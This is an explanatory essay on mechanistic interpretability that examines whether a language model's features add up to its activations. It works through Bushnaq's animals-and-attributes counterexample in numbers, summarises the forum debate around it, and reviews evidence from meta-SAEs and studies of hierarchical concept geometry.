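# Circuit analysis when a model's features do not add up to its activations

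## Features, activations and the assumption that features add up

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the modern form of the field to a 2020 research programme that treated networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. The typical result is a circuit, which is the part of a network that carries out one computation, drawn as a graph of variables and their influences on one another. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives a well-known example, in which a language model completes "Mr D" with "urs" because "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in the text. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) marks "urs" as having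 followed "D". A later head uses this mark to make "urs" more likely as the next word fragment.

A researcher who wants to draw such a graph for a new computation first has to choose the nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses single neurons, the obvious candidates, but one neuron often responds to unrelated things. For example, the paper labels the positive values of neuron 1834 in layer 31 with the token "applications" and the phrase "on", and its negative values with conjunctions, especially "but". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take such mixing as a reason to look for other units. The usual replacement is the feature, and graphs with features as nodes tend to rely on an assumption about how features make up the network's internal state.

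### Terms

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in the input. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI language model that researchers still use for tests, the word "elephant" in a sentence has an activation vector of 768 numbers at each of the model's 12 layers.

A feature is a variable that the network's own computations use, such as a number that tracks how positive the sentiment of the text is. In *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, Lawrence Chan distinguishes three meanings of the word: the primitives of the algorithm that the network runs, any salient property of the input that one can find and manipulate in the network, and, in theoretical work, something the theorist takes as given. The argument about whether features add up concerns the first meaning, under which a property that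 a probe can detect is a feature only if some circuit uses it.

A circuit reads a feature's value by projection. It multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of a fixed vector, called the read direction, and adds up the products (the dot product). The write direction is the vector that a circuit adds to the activation when it outputs something. In the Dursley example, the earlier head adds its mark along a write direction, and the later head detects the mark using a read direction. The two directions can differ, because a read direction can be angled away from other features that would disturb the measurement. *stefanhex's shortform* argues that, even with uncorrelated features, the best direction for detecting whether a statement is true differs from the best direction for pushing the model towards treating it as true.

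A dictionary is a set of vectors whose weighted sum is meant to reproduce the activation. It usually holds far more vectors than the activation has dimensions. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire used 49,152 dictionary elements per layer for GPT-2 Small, or 64 per dimension. Dictionaries are this large because a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions, which is called superposition. GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions have room for many thousands of such directions. Superposition works as long as only a few features are active at once, because each active feature slightly disturbs the reading of the others.

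Researchers mostly obtain dictionaries by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few dictionary vectors. Its encoder computes a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each coefficient by a vector and adds up the results. *Methodological disaster zone* describes each decoder vector as a candidate feature direction. The most famous example is an element for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its coefficient, the model wrote about the bridge. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace that layer when researchers draw a circuit. Goodfire's dictionary elements belonged to transcoders that each write to several layers.

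### Three assumptions

In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguished three claims about features that researchers often make together. Below, $x$ is the input, $a(x)$ is the activation vector, and $f_i$ is the vector for feature $i$.

1. *Features are scalars.* On input $x$, feature $i$ has a value $c_i(x)$ that is a single number.
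2. *Features are linearly readable.* A projection approximately recovers the value: $c_i(x) \approx f_i \cdot a(x)$.
3. *Features add up.* The activation is the sum of all the features, each value times its vector: $a(x) = \sum_i c_i(x)\, f_i$.

The last of these is the additive assumption. Bushnaq described it as features forming a "basis" for the activations, using the word loosely. A strict basis has exactly as many vectors as the space has dimensions, and each activation can be written in terms of it in only one way. Bushnaq also meant to include the overcomplete dictionaries that SAEs learn, where the same activation has infinitely many decompositions and a sparsity criterion is needed to select one. He noted that "dictionary" or "frame" would be more accurate.

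The assumption requires $a(x)$ to equal the sum of the vectors $f_i$ weighted by the coefficients $c_i(x)$ that the model's circuits read. A sum that equals $a(x)$ but uses other weights does not satisfy it.

Bushnaq complained that people discuss and test the claims about scalars and readability but assume the claim about sums, as if it followed from them. He guessed that linear readability mostly holds in real models and that the other two claims are false. Language models seem to consist of many circuits, and he saw little reason for all of them to share one set of directions.

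### Why the readings do not imply the sum

The confusion has an understandable source, which is that the inference nearly works in the opposite direction. Suppose the additive assumption holds with vectors of length one, and project the activation onto $f_i$:

$$f_i \cdot a(x) = c_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j(x)\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$$

The first term is the value that the circuit needs. The rest is interference, which stays small when the directions are nearly orthogonal and few features are active. Most theory in the area starts by assuming that activations are sums of features, and it then takes little further assumption to show that the features can be read.

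Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish "linear representation" (the activation is a sum of features) from "linear accessibility" (a projection recovers each feature's value), and note that earlier work often treats the two as equivalent. They also ask how many dimensions $d$ a layer needs to hold $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at a time. If any decoding method is allowed, $d$ on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. If every value must be read with a dot product, $d$ must grow almost with the square of $k$. A layer's activation can therefore be a sum of features whose values no projection recovers. They also show that a feature's vector in the sum and the vector that reads it can point in noticeably different directions. For the reading to work, each feature's vector in the sum must be nearly orthogonal to the vectors that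 read the *other* features.

The inference that Bushnaq attacked runs from readability to the sum, and it fails for a simpler reason. Take the case where the readings are exact, so that $c_i(x) = f_i \cdot a(x)$, and put this into the additive formula:

$$a(x) = \Big(\sum_i f_i f_i^{\top}\Big)\, a(x)$$

The matrix in brackets has to leave every activation unchanged, which it does if the $f_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the space. But some circuits in a layer can read along one such set of directions while other circuits in the same layer read along a second set, a rotated copy of the first. Every feature is still a single number, and every reading is still exact. Each set adds up to $a(x)$, so the two together add up to $2a(x)$. In Bushnaq's counterexample, some circuits read a thousand animals and others read fifty attributes of animals from the same fifty dimensions. It works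 the same way, except that a thousand directions in fifty dimensions can only be nearly perpendicular.

Rescaling the coefficients would correct the total, but they would then no longer equal the numbers that the circuits read, and the purpose of the assumption was to make them equal.

A researcher can check the claims about scalars and readability one feature at a time, by fitting a probe and measuring its error. The additive assumption is about all the features together, so finding an excellent linear probe for every feature in a model would not show whether the features add up to the model's activations.

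The standard term "direction" can mean either a vector that one projects onto or a vector that one adds. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit the hypothesis's popularity to a 2022 formulation in which networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. By their count, 5 papers had used the hypothesis by name by the end of 2022 and 612 had by December 2025, and a large share of these simply assume it to justify probes, SAEs or steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists properties of increasing strength that a "linear direction" might have: the feature correlates with a projection, different features have orthogonal directions, and the whole representation decomposes into atomic features. Only the last comes close to the assumption that features add up.

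### Where the tools rely on it

SAE training penalises the distance between the activation and a weighted sum $\sum_j h_j(x)\, d_j$, where the $d_j$ are dictionary vectors and the $h_j$ their coefficients. A low error shows that a sparse sum reproduces the activation, but not that the $h_j$ are variables of the model. Calling them "the model's features" relies on the additive assumption. The same holds for transcoders on the output side, since transcoders also predict a layer's output as a weighted sum.

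Circuit graphs inherit the problem through their edges. Suppose a circuit reads along the direction $r$, and an SAE has rewritten the activation without error. The reading then splits into one term per dictionary element:

$$r \cdot a(x) = \sum_j h_j(x)\,(r \cdot d_j)$$

Each term is an attribution, a number for how much one node of the graph contributed to another on this input, and the attributions sum to the total. This arithmetic is correct for any dictionary that reproduces the activation, whether or not the model uses the dictionary's elements in its computation. If $r$ lines up with a dictionary vector, the graph shows one strong edge and perhaps some faint ones. If $r$ belongs to a set of directions that the dictionary lacks, the same reading is split across many small edges, and a simple circuit looks complicated. The natural remedy, adding the missing variable as another node with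 its full value, makes the attributions overshoot the total because the existing terms already include that variable's contribution.

### Two other ways for features to be awkward

Two better-known problems are closely related to this one. First, some features appear to need more than one number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B for features with several dimensions and found that the days of the week lie on a circle. This breaks the assumption that features are scalars. Second, some features are single numbers that no projection recovers, so linear readability fails. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric rings.

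A linear probe can also fail because researchers chose the wrong variable to test. In a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves, linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. Linear probes for whether a stone belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent reached 99%, which showed that the information was linearly readable.

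The nonlinear counterexamples that Lee and colleagues tabulate are mostly rings, circles and spirals, and all of them concern how an individual feature is laid out in activation space. None shows scalar, readable features that fail to add up. A model could pass every test of how individual features are laid out and still break the additive assumption.

### Whether there are elementary features at all

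Bushnaq acknowledged that the three numbered claims rest on another, which he called assumption 0, that it is meaningful to describe a model in terms of elementary features. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, makes the fullest case against taking this for granted in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith accepts the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many features as directions, but questions the strong hypothesis that they represent all or nearly all their features this way. Many researchers combine the strong hypothesis with the idea that each direction stands for one simple concept that humans can understand. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

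Part of the argument is about what counts as "simple", since "dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. If a network stores three colours and three shapes, six directions describe it, but a sufficiently wide SAE may learn nine, one for each coloured shape. An even wider SAE can end up with one dictionary entry per data point, which describes the data without explaining it. Some variables may also have no meaning in terms of the input, like a loop counter in a program, which makes sense only to someone who already understands the program.

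The deeper objection rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit representation, where some part of a system stands for a thing, and tacit representation, where the system merely behaves as if it knew the thing. A chess player with a mental copy of the rule for knights would still need something to apply it, so at some point there must be machinery that follows a rule without representing it. Smith's starkest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. When it prefers one move to another because a search two hundred moves deep found a better outcome, there may be no internal variable that holds the reason. On this view, circuits could be more fundamental than features, and features could be a by-product of some circuits.

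It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Engineers wrapped AlphaZero's search around a network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The example therefore proves that tacit computation is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. Smith also grants that a search for explicit features can turn up worrying ones, but doubts that anyone could certify a model as safe by inspecting all its features.

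Chan is more relaxed about this question. His toy network sorts red and blue eggs and cubes, and one can describe the same layer by two properties (colour and shape), by four kinds of object, or by a list of every example. He argues that even a description that does not match the network's own variables can be useful, just as splitting inputs into cases helps a programmer test software. In his example, though, the next layer reads mainly colour and shape, along with some less important properties, so there is more reason to treat the description by properties as the real one. In Bushnaq's model, different circuits read the two kinds of variable, so neither description can be singled out as the real one.

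Smith's essay is sceptical, but it still includes the additive assumption in a definition. The essay calls a direction an "atom", and Smith explains in a footnote that one can decompose the network's representation at a given site into a combination of atoms with their activations.

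## An example with animals and attributes, worked in numbers

In forum writing collected in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, Bushnaq described an imaginary language model that stores a thousand animals in fifty dimensions of its activation vector. Each animal has its own direction, and the animals are sparse features because most text mentions few or none of them. Fifty other directions stand for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length, and span the same fifty dimensions. An elephant is therefore both one feature with the value 1 and a particular setting of fifty attributes.

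Some of the model's circuits read animals. They look up facts about elephants or parrots, or combine "space" with "cat" to make rainbows more likely. Other circuits read attributes. One might infer from a furry animal in the room that people with allergies could have problems. Some attributes also apply to things other than animals. The model uses the same size direction for houses and economies, so a circuit that stores a fact about economic growth may read it. Since circuits read both animals and attributes, this model has 1,050 features in fifty dimensions.

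A version with four animals and four attributes is small enough to check by hand. It also avoids the superposition that comes with a thousand directions in fifty dimensions, which would make the example harder to follow.

### Four animals in four dimensions

Let the four entries of the activation vector measure size, wildness, greyness and living on land. A negative number means the opposite, so −½ for size means small. The animals have these directions:

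| | Size | Wild | Grey | Land-dwelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Rabbit (a pet) | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| Grey parrot | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| Fox | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |

Each row has length one, and any two rows are exactly perpendicular. For the elephant and the rabbit, the products of matching entries are −¼, −¼, ¼ and ¼, which add up to zero. The products for each of the other five pairs also add up to zero. Four perpendicular directions fit into four dimensions, so this example doesn't involve superposition.

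When the text mentions an elephant, the activation is $a = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. A circuit that reads along the elephant direction gets 1, and circuits that read along the other three animal directions get 0. A circuit that reads any one of the attributes gets ½. Multiplying each reading by its direction and adding up gives

$$\text{animals:}\quad 1 \cdot (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12) = a$$

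$$\text{attributes:}\quad \tfrac12(1,0,0,0) + \tfrac12(0,1,0,0) + \tfrac12(0,0,1,0) + \tfrac12(0,0,0,1) = a$$

$$\text{all eight:}\quad (1,1,1,1) = 2a$$

The total is twice the activation for every other input as well, because each set of directions is complete by itself. For example, a large house might have the activation $(1,0,0,0)$. The attribute sum reproduces this with one term, and the animal sum reproduces it as half the elephant direction minus half of each of the rabbit, parrot and fox directions.

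### Three graphs of one model

Suppose a researcher wants to draw the inputs of two circuits. The *elephant reader* projects the activation onto the elephant direction and uses the result to recall that elephants are afraid of mice. The *size reader* projects onto the size axis and uses the result to judge whether something fits in a car. The researcher can choose the animals, the attributes or all eight features as nodes. The table gives the weight of each edge. An edge's attribution on a particular input is its weight times the value that the circuits read for the node.

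| Nodes | Edges into the elephant reader | Edges into the size reader |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | elephant 1 | elephant ½, rabbit −½, parrot −½, fox −½ |
| Attributes | size ½, wild ½, grey ½, land ½ | size 1 |
| All eight, at half strength | elephant ½, each attribute ¼ | size ½, elephant ¼, each other animal −¼ |

When the nodes are animals, the elephant reader looks as simple as it is. The size reader has four edges, and the researcher has to work out from the pattern of their signs that it reads size. This is easy with four animals, but in Bushnaq's model the same circuit has a thousand small edges.

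Sparsity partly hides this problem. On a sentence about an elephant, only the elephant node is active, so the graph shows a single edge of ½ into the size reader. On a sentence about a rabbit, it shows a single edge of −½ from a different node. As Bushnaq noted, the edges usually go to a small and changing set of animals. Each graph looks simple, but a researcher who collects them gets a list of animals with a number for each. The circuit reads one number for size, which also works for houses, but the researcher could easily conclude from the list that it has memorised animals.

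With attributes as nodes, the size reader becomes simple and the elephant reader has four edges of ½. On an elephant sentence, each edge contributes ½ × ½ = ¼, and the four add up to 1. Sparsity does not make the circuit smaller here, because every attribute has a non-zero value whenever the text mentions any animal. In the large model, the circuit for cats in space would have fifty edges for the cat alone, to features like size and furriness.

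If all eight features are included at half strength, they sum to $a$ again, but neither circuit looks simple, a result Bushnaq called "the worst of both worlds". The elephant reader gets ½ from the elephant node and ⅛ from each of the four attributes, for a total of 1. The size reader gets ¼ from the size node and ¼ from the elephant node, for a total of ½.

### Why no rescaling helps

Joseph Miller, a commenter in the thread, asked why this was a problem, since a thousand animal directions in fifty dimensions are already overcomplete and adding fifty attributes makes them only slightly more so. Bushnaq replied that a dictionary can contain all 1,050 directions, but its coefficients cannot equal the 1,050 values that the circuits read.

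That depends on the length of the dictionary vectors. If we halve the vectors and leave the coefficients unchanged, the elephant node in the small example has the value 1 and the size node has the value ½. These match the values the circuits read, and the weighted sum is exactly $a$. But the edges do not improve, because the elephant reader still gets only half of its input from the elephant node. The argument is therefore more robust when it is about edges.

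Let $r_i$ be the read direction of circuit $i$, $c_j$ the value of node $j$, and $d_j$ the vector that node $j$ adds to the activation per unit of its value, so that $a = \sum_j c_j d_j$. Node $j$ contributes $c_j\,(r_i \cdot d_j)$ to the circuit's reading. For each circuit to read its own node's full value and nothing from the other nodes, $r_i \cdot d_j$ must be 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.

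Four dimensions have room for at most four such pairs. Suppose the first four satisfy the condition. Their vectors $d_1, \dots, d_4$ must be linearly independent, because if some weighted sum of them were zero, projecting it onto $r_1$ would show that the first weight is zero, and likewise for the others. Four independent vectors span a four-dimensional space, so any fifth vector $d_5$ is a weighted sum of them. But $r_5$ must give 0 on each of the four, so it also gives 0 on $d_5$, where it should give 1. In matrix terms, the condition requires a product of matrices to equal the identity matrix, which has rank $n$, the number of features, but the product's rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

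This rules out every choice of read directions and dictionary vectors, not just the halving. If the node values are the readings $r_j \cdot a$ and the sum reproduces every activation, then $\sum_j d_j r_j^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. Its trace, 4, equals the sum of the $r_j \cdot d_j$. With eight features, a circuit's own node therefore has an average weight of only ½, whichever vectors are chosen. A different dictionary can give the elephant reader more weight, but only by taking it from other readers.

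A researcher could also ignore the sum and draw one edge by hand from each feature to its reader. The drawing would correctly show what each circuit reads, but its nodes would no longer be separate parts of the activation, which becomes a problem when someone ablates one of them.

### Why near-orthogonality is enough for the animals alone

If the unwanted products $r_i \cdot d_j$ must be exactly zero, the rank argument rules out a thousand animals in fifty dimensions even without any attributes, which superposition is supposed to allow. But the products only have to be small, as long as few features are active.

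Two unrelated unit vectors in fifty dimensions typically have a dot product of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{50} \approx \pm 0.14$. When the text mentions only an elephant, the other 999 animal nodes are zero, so their weights of about ±0.14 contribute nothing. When a parrot appears as well, the elephant reader's value is about 1 ± 0.14 instead of 1, and a circuit can tolerate that error.

Adding the attributes breaks this condition. The elephant direction has fifty attribute components, each about 0.14 in size. On an elephant sentence, each attribute node takes the value of its component, and the elephant reader weights the node by the same component again. Each contribution is about 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02, which looks negligible, but there are fifty of them:

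$$50 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}} = 1$$

The contributions cannot cancel because each is a squared number, so none is negative. Fifty terms of the same size with random signs would add up to an error of only about 0.14. Here the fifty contributions add up to the entire signal, just as the four terms of ½ × ½ do in the small example.

Comparing directions in pairs would not reveal the difference, because the elephant direction is about as close to "size" as it is to "parrot", with a dot product of around 0.14 in both cases. But an elephant always comes with its fifty attribute values, whereas parrots appear independently of elephants. If the attribute values count as active features, a single elephant activates 51 features in a space of fifty dimensions. Garg and colleagues' formula for non-linear decoding would then require about 150 dimensions, before any constant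 factor.

The size reader in the animal graph has a related problem. Its edge from the elephant node has a weight of only 0.14, but that accounts for the entire size reading on an elephant sentence. A researcher who hides edges below 0.2 to tidy the graph would disconnect the size reader.

In the large model, unlike the small one, the animal sum equals $a$ only if the coefficients are cleaned up to 1 for the elephant and 0 for the rest. Raw projections leave small errors for the other 999 animals, and these errors add up. If the thousand directions are spread evenly, the sum of all raw readings times their directions is about 1,000/50 = 20 times the activation. Circuits therefore have to filter out small readings, for example with a threshold, before the animals add up to $a$.

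### Whether sparsity can pick the right description

David Chanin, the thread's main critic, is first author of *A Is for Absorption*, a 2025 study of how sparse autoencoders split and absorb features (ML Anthology, *Chanin, David*). He pointed out that even with an overcomplete dictionary, a penalty on the total size of the coefficients can still pick out the true sum if it is sparse.

In the four-dimensional example, the penalty for an elephant is 1 when written as an elephant and 4 × ½ = 2 when written as attributes. The penalty for the large house is 1 when written as size and 2 when written as a mixture of animals. Minimizing the penalty therefore selects the elephant for the first and size for the second, which gives a short description of the data. But on the elephant sentence it sets the size node to zero while the size reader gets ½, so a researcher would conclude that size played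 no part. Bushnaq made the same point in general terms, replying that the magnitudes in such a dictionary do not match the values that linear probes and the model's circuits read. The reply is correct because sparse recovery assumes that the true features are sparse, whereas the attributes here are not sparse.

Logan Riggs was more sympathetic to Bushnaq's argument and suggested allowing different mixtures for different inputs. A particularly cute rabbit would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute", which is shorter than a list of attributes or a list of animals. Short descriptions can still mislead. Take a slightly oversized rabbit in the small example, with the activation

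$$(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12) + \tfrac14(1,0,0,0) = (-\tfrac14, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$$

The shortest list is rabbit at 1 and size at ¼. The size reader gets −¼, because a slightly oversized rabbit is still a small animal, so the node's value and the value the circuit reads have opposite signs. Riggs had also remarked that an arbitrarily complicated encoder might combine the two sets, though it would be horribly convoluted. Bushnaq answered that the problem would remain even if researchers could use any encoder and somehow knew which one to pick.

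### Whether the animals are features at all

Chanin objected more fundamentally to the premise. If an elephant is just large, wild, grey and so on, then the model has no elephant direction separate from the attributes that usually occur together in elephants. On this view, the attributes are the basic units because they can vary freely, and the animals are common combinations of them. Another commenter, Adam Newgas, agreed, and argued that a circuit storing the elephant's fear of mice would in effect check for "grey and big and mammal". That description is annoying to repeat throughout the model, but it is accurate.

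Bushnaq did not mind if people called the attributes basic. Some directions in the space would still be special because circuits read them, and those circuits would still be hard to recognise in a graph made of attributes. Besides, every feature in a network is a combination of neurons. If being a combination disqualified a feature, researchers would have to explain everything in terms of neurons, an approach that has not worked well.

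This reply succeeds if a feature is a variable that the network's computations use, because that definition does not require features to vary independently. The arithmetic does not favour the attributes either, since in the small example size is a combination of four animals in the same sense that an elephant is a combination of four attributes. Chanin does have a point about the word "concept". If having the concept of an elephant means being able to think of an elephant with any properties, then this model does not have it.

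Chanin also compared the animals to the "red triangle" problem, in which an SAE learns coloured shapes although the network represents colour and shape separately, so we shouldn't conclude that "red triangle" is one of the network's variables. The comparison fails as an objection to Bushnaq's example because he stipulated that circuits read "elephant", whereas no circuit in the other network reads "red triangle".

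It is still a good warning about real models. A network could draw animals from fifty settings, such as furriness and tail length, without anything after the layer that holds those settings reading "giraffe". An SAE trained on the settings might well find a giraffe entry only because the training data contained many giraffes. Chanin's diagnosis would be right for this network and wrong for Bushnaq's, even though the two could have identical activations at that layer. A researcher can tell them apart only by examining the circuits that read the activations.

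### Tiny elephants and pink elephants

Bushnaq suggested two ways a model could represent a tiny elephant if being large is part of being an elephant. The first is to add a "tiny" vector to the elephant vector, which causes interference of about 0.14. If "tiny" is the opposite of "size", the elephant readout is 0.86 instead of 1, which still clearly indicates an elephant. A circuit can also read along the sum of the two directions and store facts about tiny elephants there. The second is to give tiny elephants their own direction, as if they were a new species. Bushnaq called this species the "exampledon", an animal that happens to look like a tiny elephant.

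J Bostock asked whether the difference between the two lay mainly in what the model does later. Suppose exampledons have bright purple spleens, and none of the fifty attributes records this. The model would need a later circuit that outputs "purple" when "exampledon" and "spleen" are both present. That seems right, and it fits a definition of features that depends on the circuits.

The four-dimensional example makes the objection look stronger than it is. Flipping only the elephant's size gives $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. All four animal readers output ½ on this activation, so the model cannot distinguish a tiny elephant from a rabbit, a parrot or a fox. In fifty dimensions, however, flipping one typical attribute lowers the elephant reading only from 1 to 0.96.

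Changing several attributes at once is harder. Chanin wanted a model to be able to distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same properties. Bushnaq conceded that his model cannot combine elephants with arbitrary attributes, but argued that a model with random feature directions cannot either. In fifty dimensions, only around $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ features can be active together, and fewer if the model also has to compute with them. Seven makes sense as a worst-case limit because seven interference terms of 0.14 with the same sign add up to about 1, as large as the elephant's own signal.

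Both of them were partly right about identical attributes. Setting the size and wildness of the four-dimensional elephant to the rabbit's values produces the rabbit vector, and no circuit can distinguish two animals with the same activation. But the model can add attributes on top of an animal. A rabbit with extra greyness of 1 has a grey reading of 1½, because rabbits already contribute ½, and the rabbit reading remains well above the others. A "cute rabbit" is therefore cuter than either "cute" or "rabbit" alone. Bushnaq did not find this strange, since associations in his own mind seemed to work that way.

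So the objection shows that the model is limited in what it can express, which Bushnaq admitted, but not that the circuits stop reading animals. Chanin gave a reason why training might leave a model in this state. If pink elephants never appear in the training data, a circuit that reads "elephant and grey" makes no mistakes on that data, so training does not push the model to separate the two.

### Facts that the model learns later

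Newgas raised a subtler problem that would arise if developers trained the finished model further, on which animal names score well in Scrabble. The model would add a direction for high-scoring words. The old circuit for the fear of mice would still read the old combination of attributes, because the new training data contain nothing about mice, but new circuits about elephants would read the old combination plus the Scrabble score. An interpretability tool that had labelled the old combination "elephant" would then have to handle two different combinations that represent elephants. Newgas argued that in an ordinary model, both circuits would refer to some remaining core of "elephant" that is independent of any particular fact.

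Adding a fifth axis for the Scrabble score shows the size of the effect. Let the elephant's new activation be $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and let a new circuit read along that direction, scaled to length one. The old and new read directions have a dot product of 0.89, so they are now different features that usually give similar readings. On an animal with the same first four attributes but a score of −½, the old circuit still reads 1, as it does for the elephant, while the new circuit's reading falls from 1.12 to 0.67.

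Bushnaq agreed that a tool that failed to distinguish the two would be bad, but did not accept that the example counted against his model in particular. In an ordinary model, further training can also shift the elephant direction slightly, for instance to move it away from newly learned features that are too close, and old circuits may keep reading the old direction. This shift is mostly arbitrary, whereas Newgas's has a meaning, but a sufficiently precise tool would detect both.

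The reply successfully defends the example, which requires circuits that read animal directions but doesn't require them all to read the same one. Newgas's main observation still holds, because the model has several elephant features and no single elephant feature underlying them.

### Giving every animal a label

In his last reply, Bushnaq said the example does not need animals made only of attributes. The thousand animals could instead occupy a hundred dimensions, fifty for the attributes and fifty in which each animal has a random direction that identifies it. Every elephant would then have a component that no list of attributes contains. He expected the same trouble with circuit graphs but wanted to double-check when he was more awake, and he later confirmed that he still believed it.

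The calculation mostly supports him. Each component of the elephant direction is now about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. A circuit that reads along the whole direction gets half of its input from the attributes (50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = ½) and half from the name tag. A dictionary of name tags and attributes reproduces the activation, but it splits this circuit's input between one large edge and fifty tiny ones. A dictionary of whole animals and attributes counts the attribute half twice, because the animal directions span a space that contains the attribute directions.

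In the variant, unlike the original, the model's features could add up to its activation. If the circuits for animal facts read only the name tag, then the features are the name tags and attributes, which add up to the activation apart from the usual interference. This would be the kind of model Chanin asked for, and an ordinary dictionary could describe it.

A circuit that reads the whole direction gets a signal of 1, with interference of about 0.1 from every other animal in the text. A circuit that reads only the name tag gets a signal of 0.71 with the same interference, so it confuses animals more easily, but unusual attributes, such as those of a tiny pink elephant, do not affect it. Training would presumably favour the whole direction if the training text often mentions several ordinary animals at once, and the name tag if it often mentions animals with unusual attributes.

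## Finding out whether a real model breaks the assumption

Bushnaq thought that cases like the animal model would be very common in language models, but this was a guess, and he offered no experiments to support it. To confirm it, a researcher would have to find two things in the same layer of a trained model:

- *Shared directions.* The direction of a concept such as "elephant" is largely a combination of the directions of other concepts, such as size and greyness.
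- *Readers at both levels.* Some circuits read the whole elephant direction, and other circuits read size.

Both are needed, because the features still add up if the circuits read only attributes, or if the animal circuits read only name tags.

Almost all the published evidence concerns shared directions. It shows how vectors lie relative to one another, but not which of them the model's circuits use.

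### Concepts that contain other concepts

One way to look for shared directions is to decompose the vectors in a dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) started with an SAE that had 49,152 dictionary vectors for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on those vectors instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had only 2,304 vectors and reconstructed each of the original 49,152 from about four of them. It decomposed the vector for Albert Einstein into vectors for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It decomposed the vector for the Android operating system into vectors for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

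These sums explained 55% of the variance of the original vectors. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Training the directions would raise that figure, but nowhere near 55%. A language model given only the parts' descriptions also picked the original vector's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Leask and colleagues could also replace the meta-SAE's vectors with the most similar ones from an ordinary SAE, retrain the encoder, and lose little accuracy.

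It is unclear what the other 45% consists of. In the last variant of the animal model, half of each animal's direction is a random name tag, so even a perfect decomposition into attributes would recover only the other half. A meta-SAE that is too small would leave a similar remainder.

A more serious limitation is that an SAE's dictionary vectors need not be directions that the model's circuits read. An SAE may learn a composed feature like Einstein just because it uses fewer active coefficients that way, as with the coloured shapes. The meta-SAE result could therefore come from a model whose circuits read only science, fame and Germany.

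Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used unembedding vectors instead of SAEs. Every token (a word or word fragment) in a language model's vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and its dot product with the final activation determines how likely the model is to output that token next. They took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words. For the nouns, the held-out words' projections onto the category's vector were close to the predicted value of 1, and those of random words were close to 0.

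Their theory says that the vector of a narrow category is the vector of the broader category plus a perpendicular part. Let $A$ be the vector for animals, $M$ the part that distinguishes mammals from other animals, and $E$ the part that distinguishes elephants from other mammals. The three category vectors are then $A$, $A+M$ and $A+M+E$. On the word "elephant", all three readings are 1, and multiplying each reading by its vector gives

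$$A + (A+M) + (A+M+E) = 3A + 2M + E,$$

although the word's own vector is only $A+M+E$. This is the overcounting from the animal model again. Park and colleagues recommended building dictionaries from the separate parts $A$, $M$ and $E$, which do add up. That is the right description if circuits read $M$, and the wrong one if they read $A+M$.

Part of this geometry is an artefact. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and found the same geometry with nonsense categories, including one of toasters, penguins and jelly, and with random, untrained unembedding vectors. A three-word example shows why. If the words have perpendicular vectors of equal length and the category's vector is their average, then each word's vector equals the average plus a part perpendicular to it, whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues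 had rescaled the space so that the word vectors spread equally in every direction (whitening), which pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular. After whitening, even words for joy looked unrelated to sadness, though one would expect them to point the opposite way.

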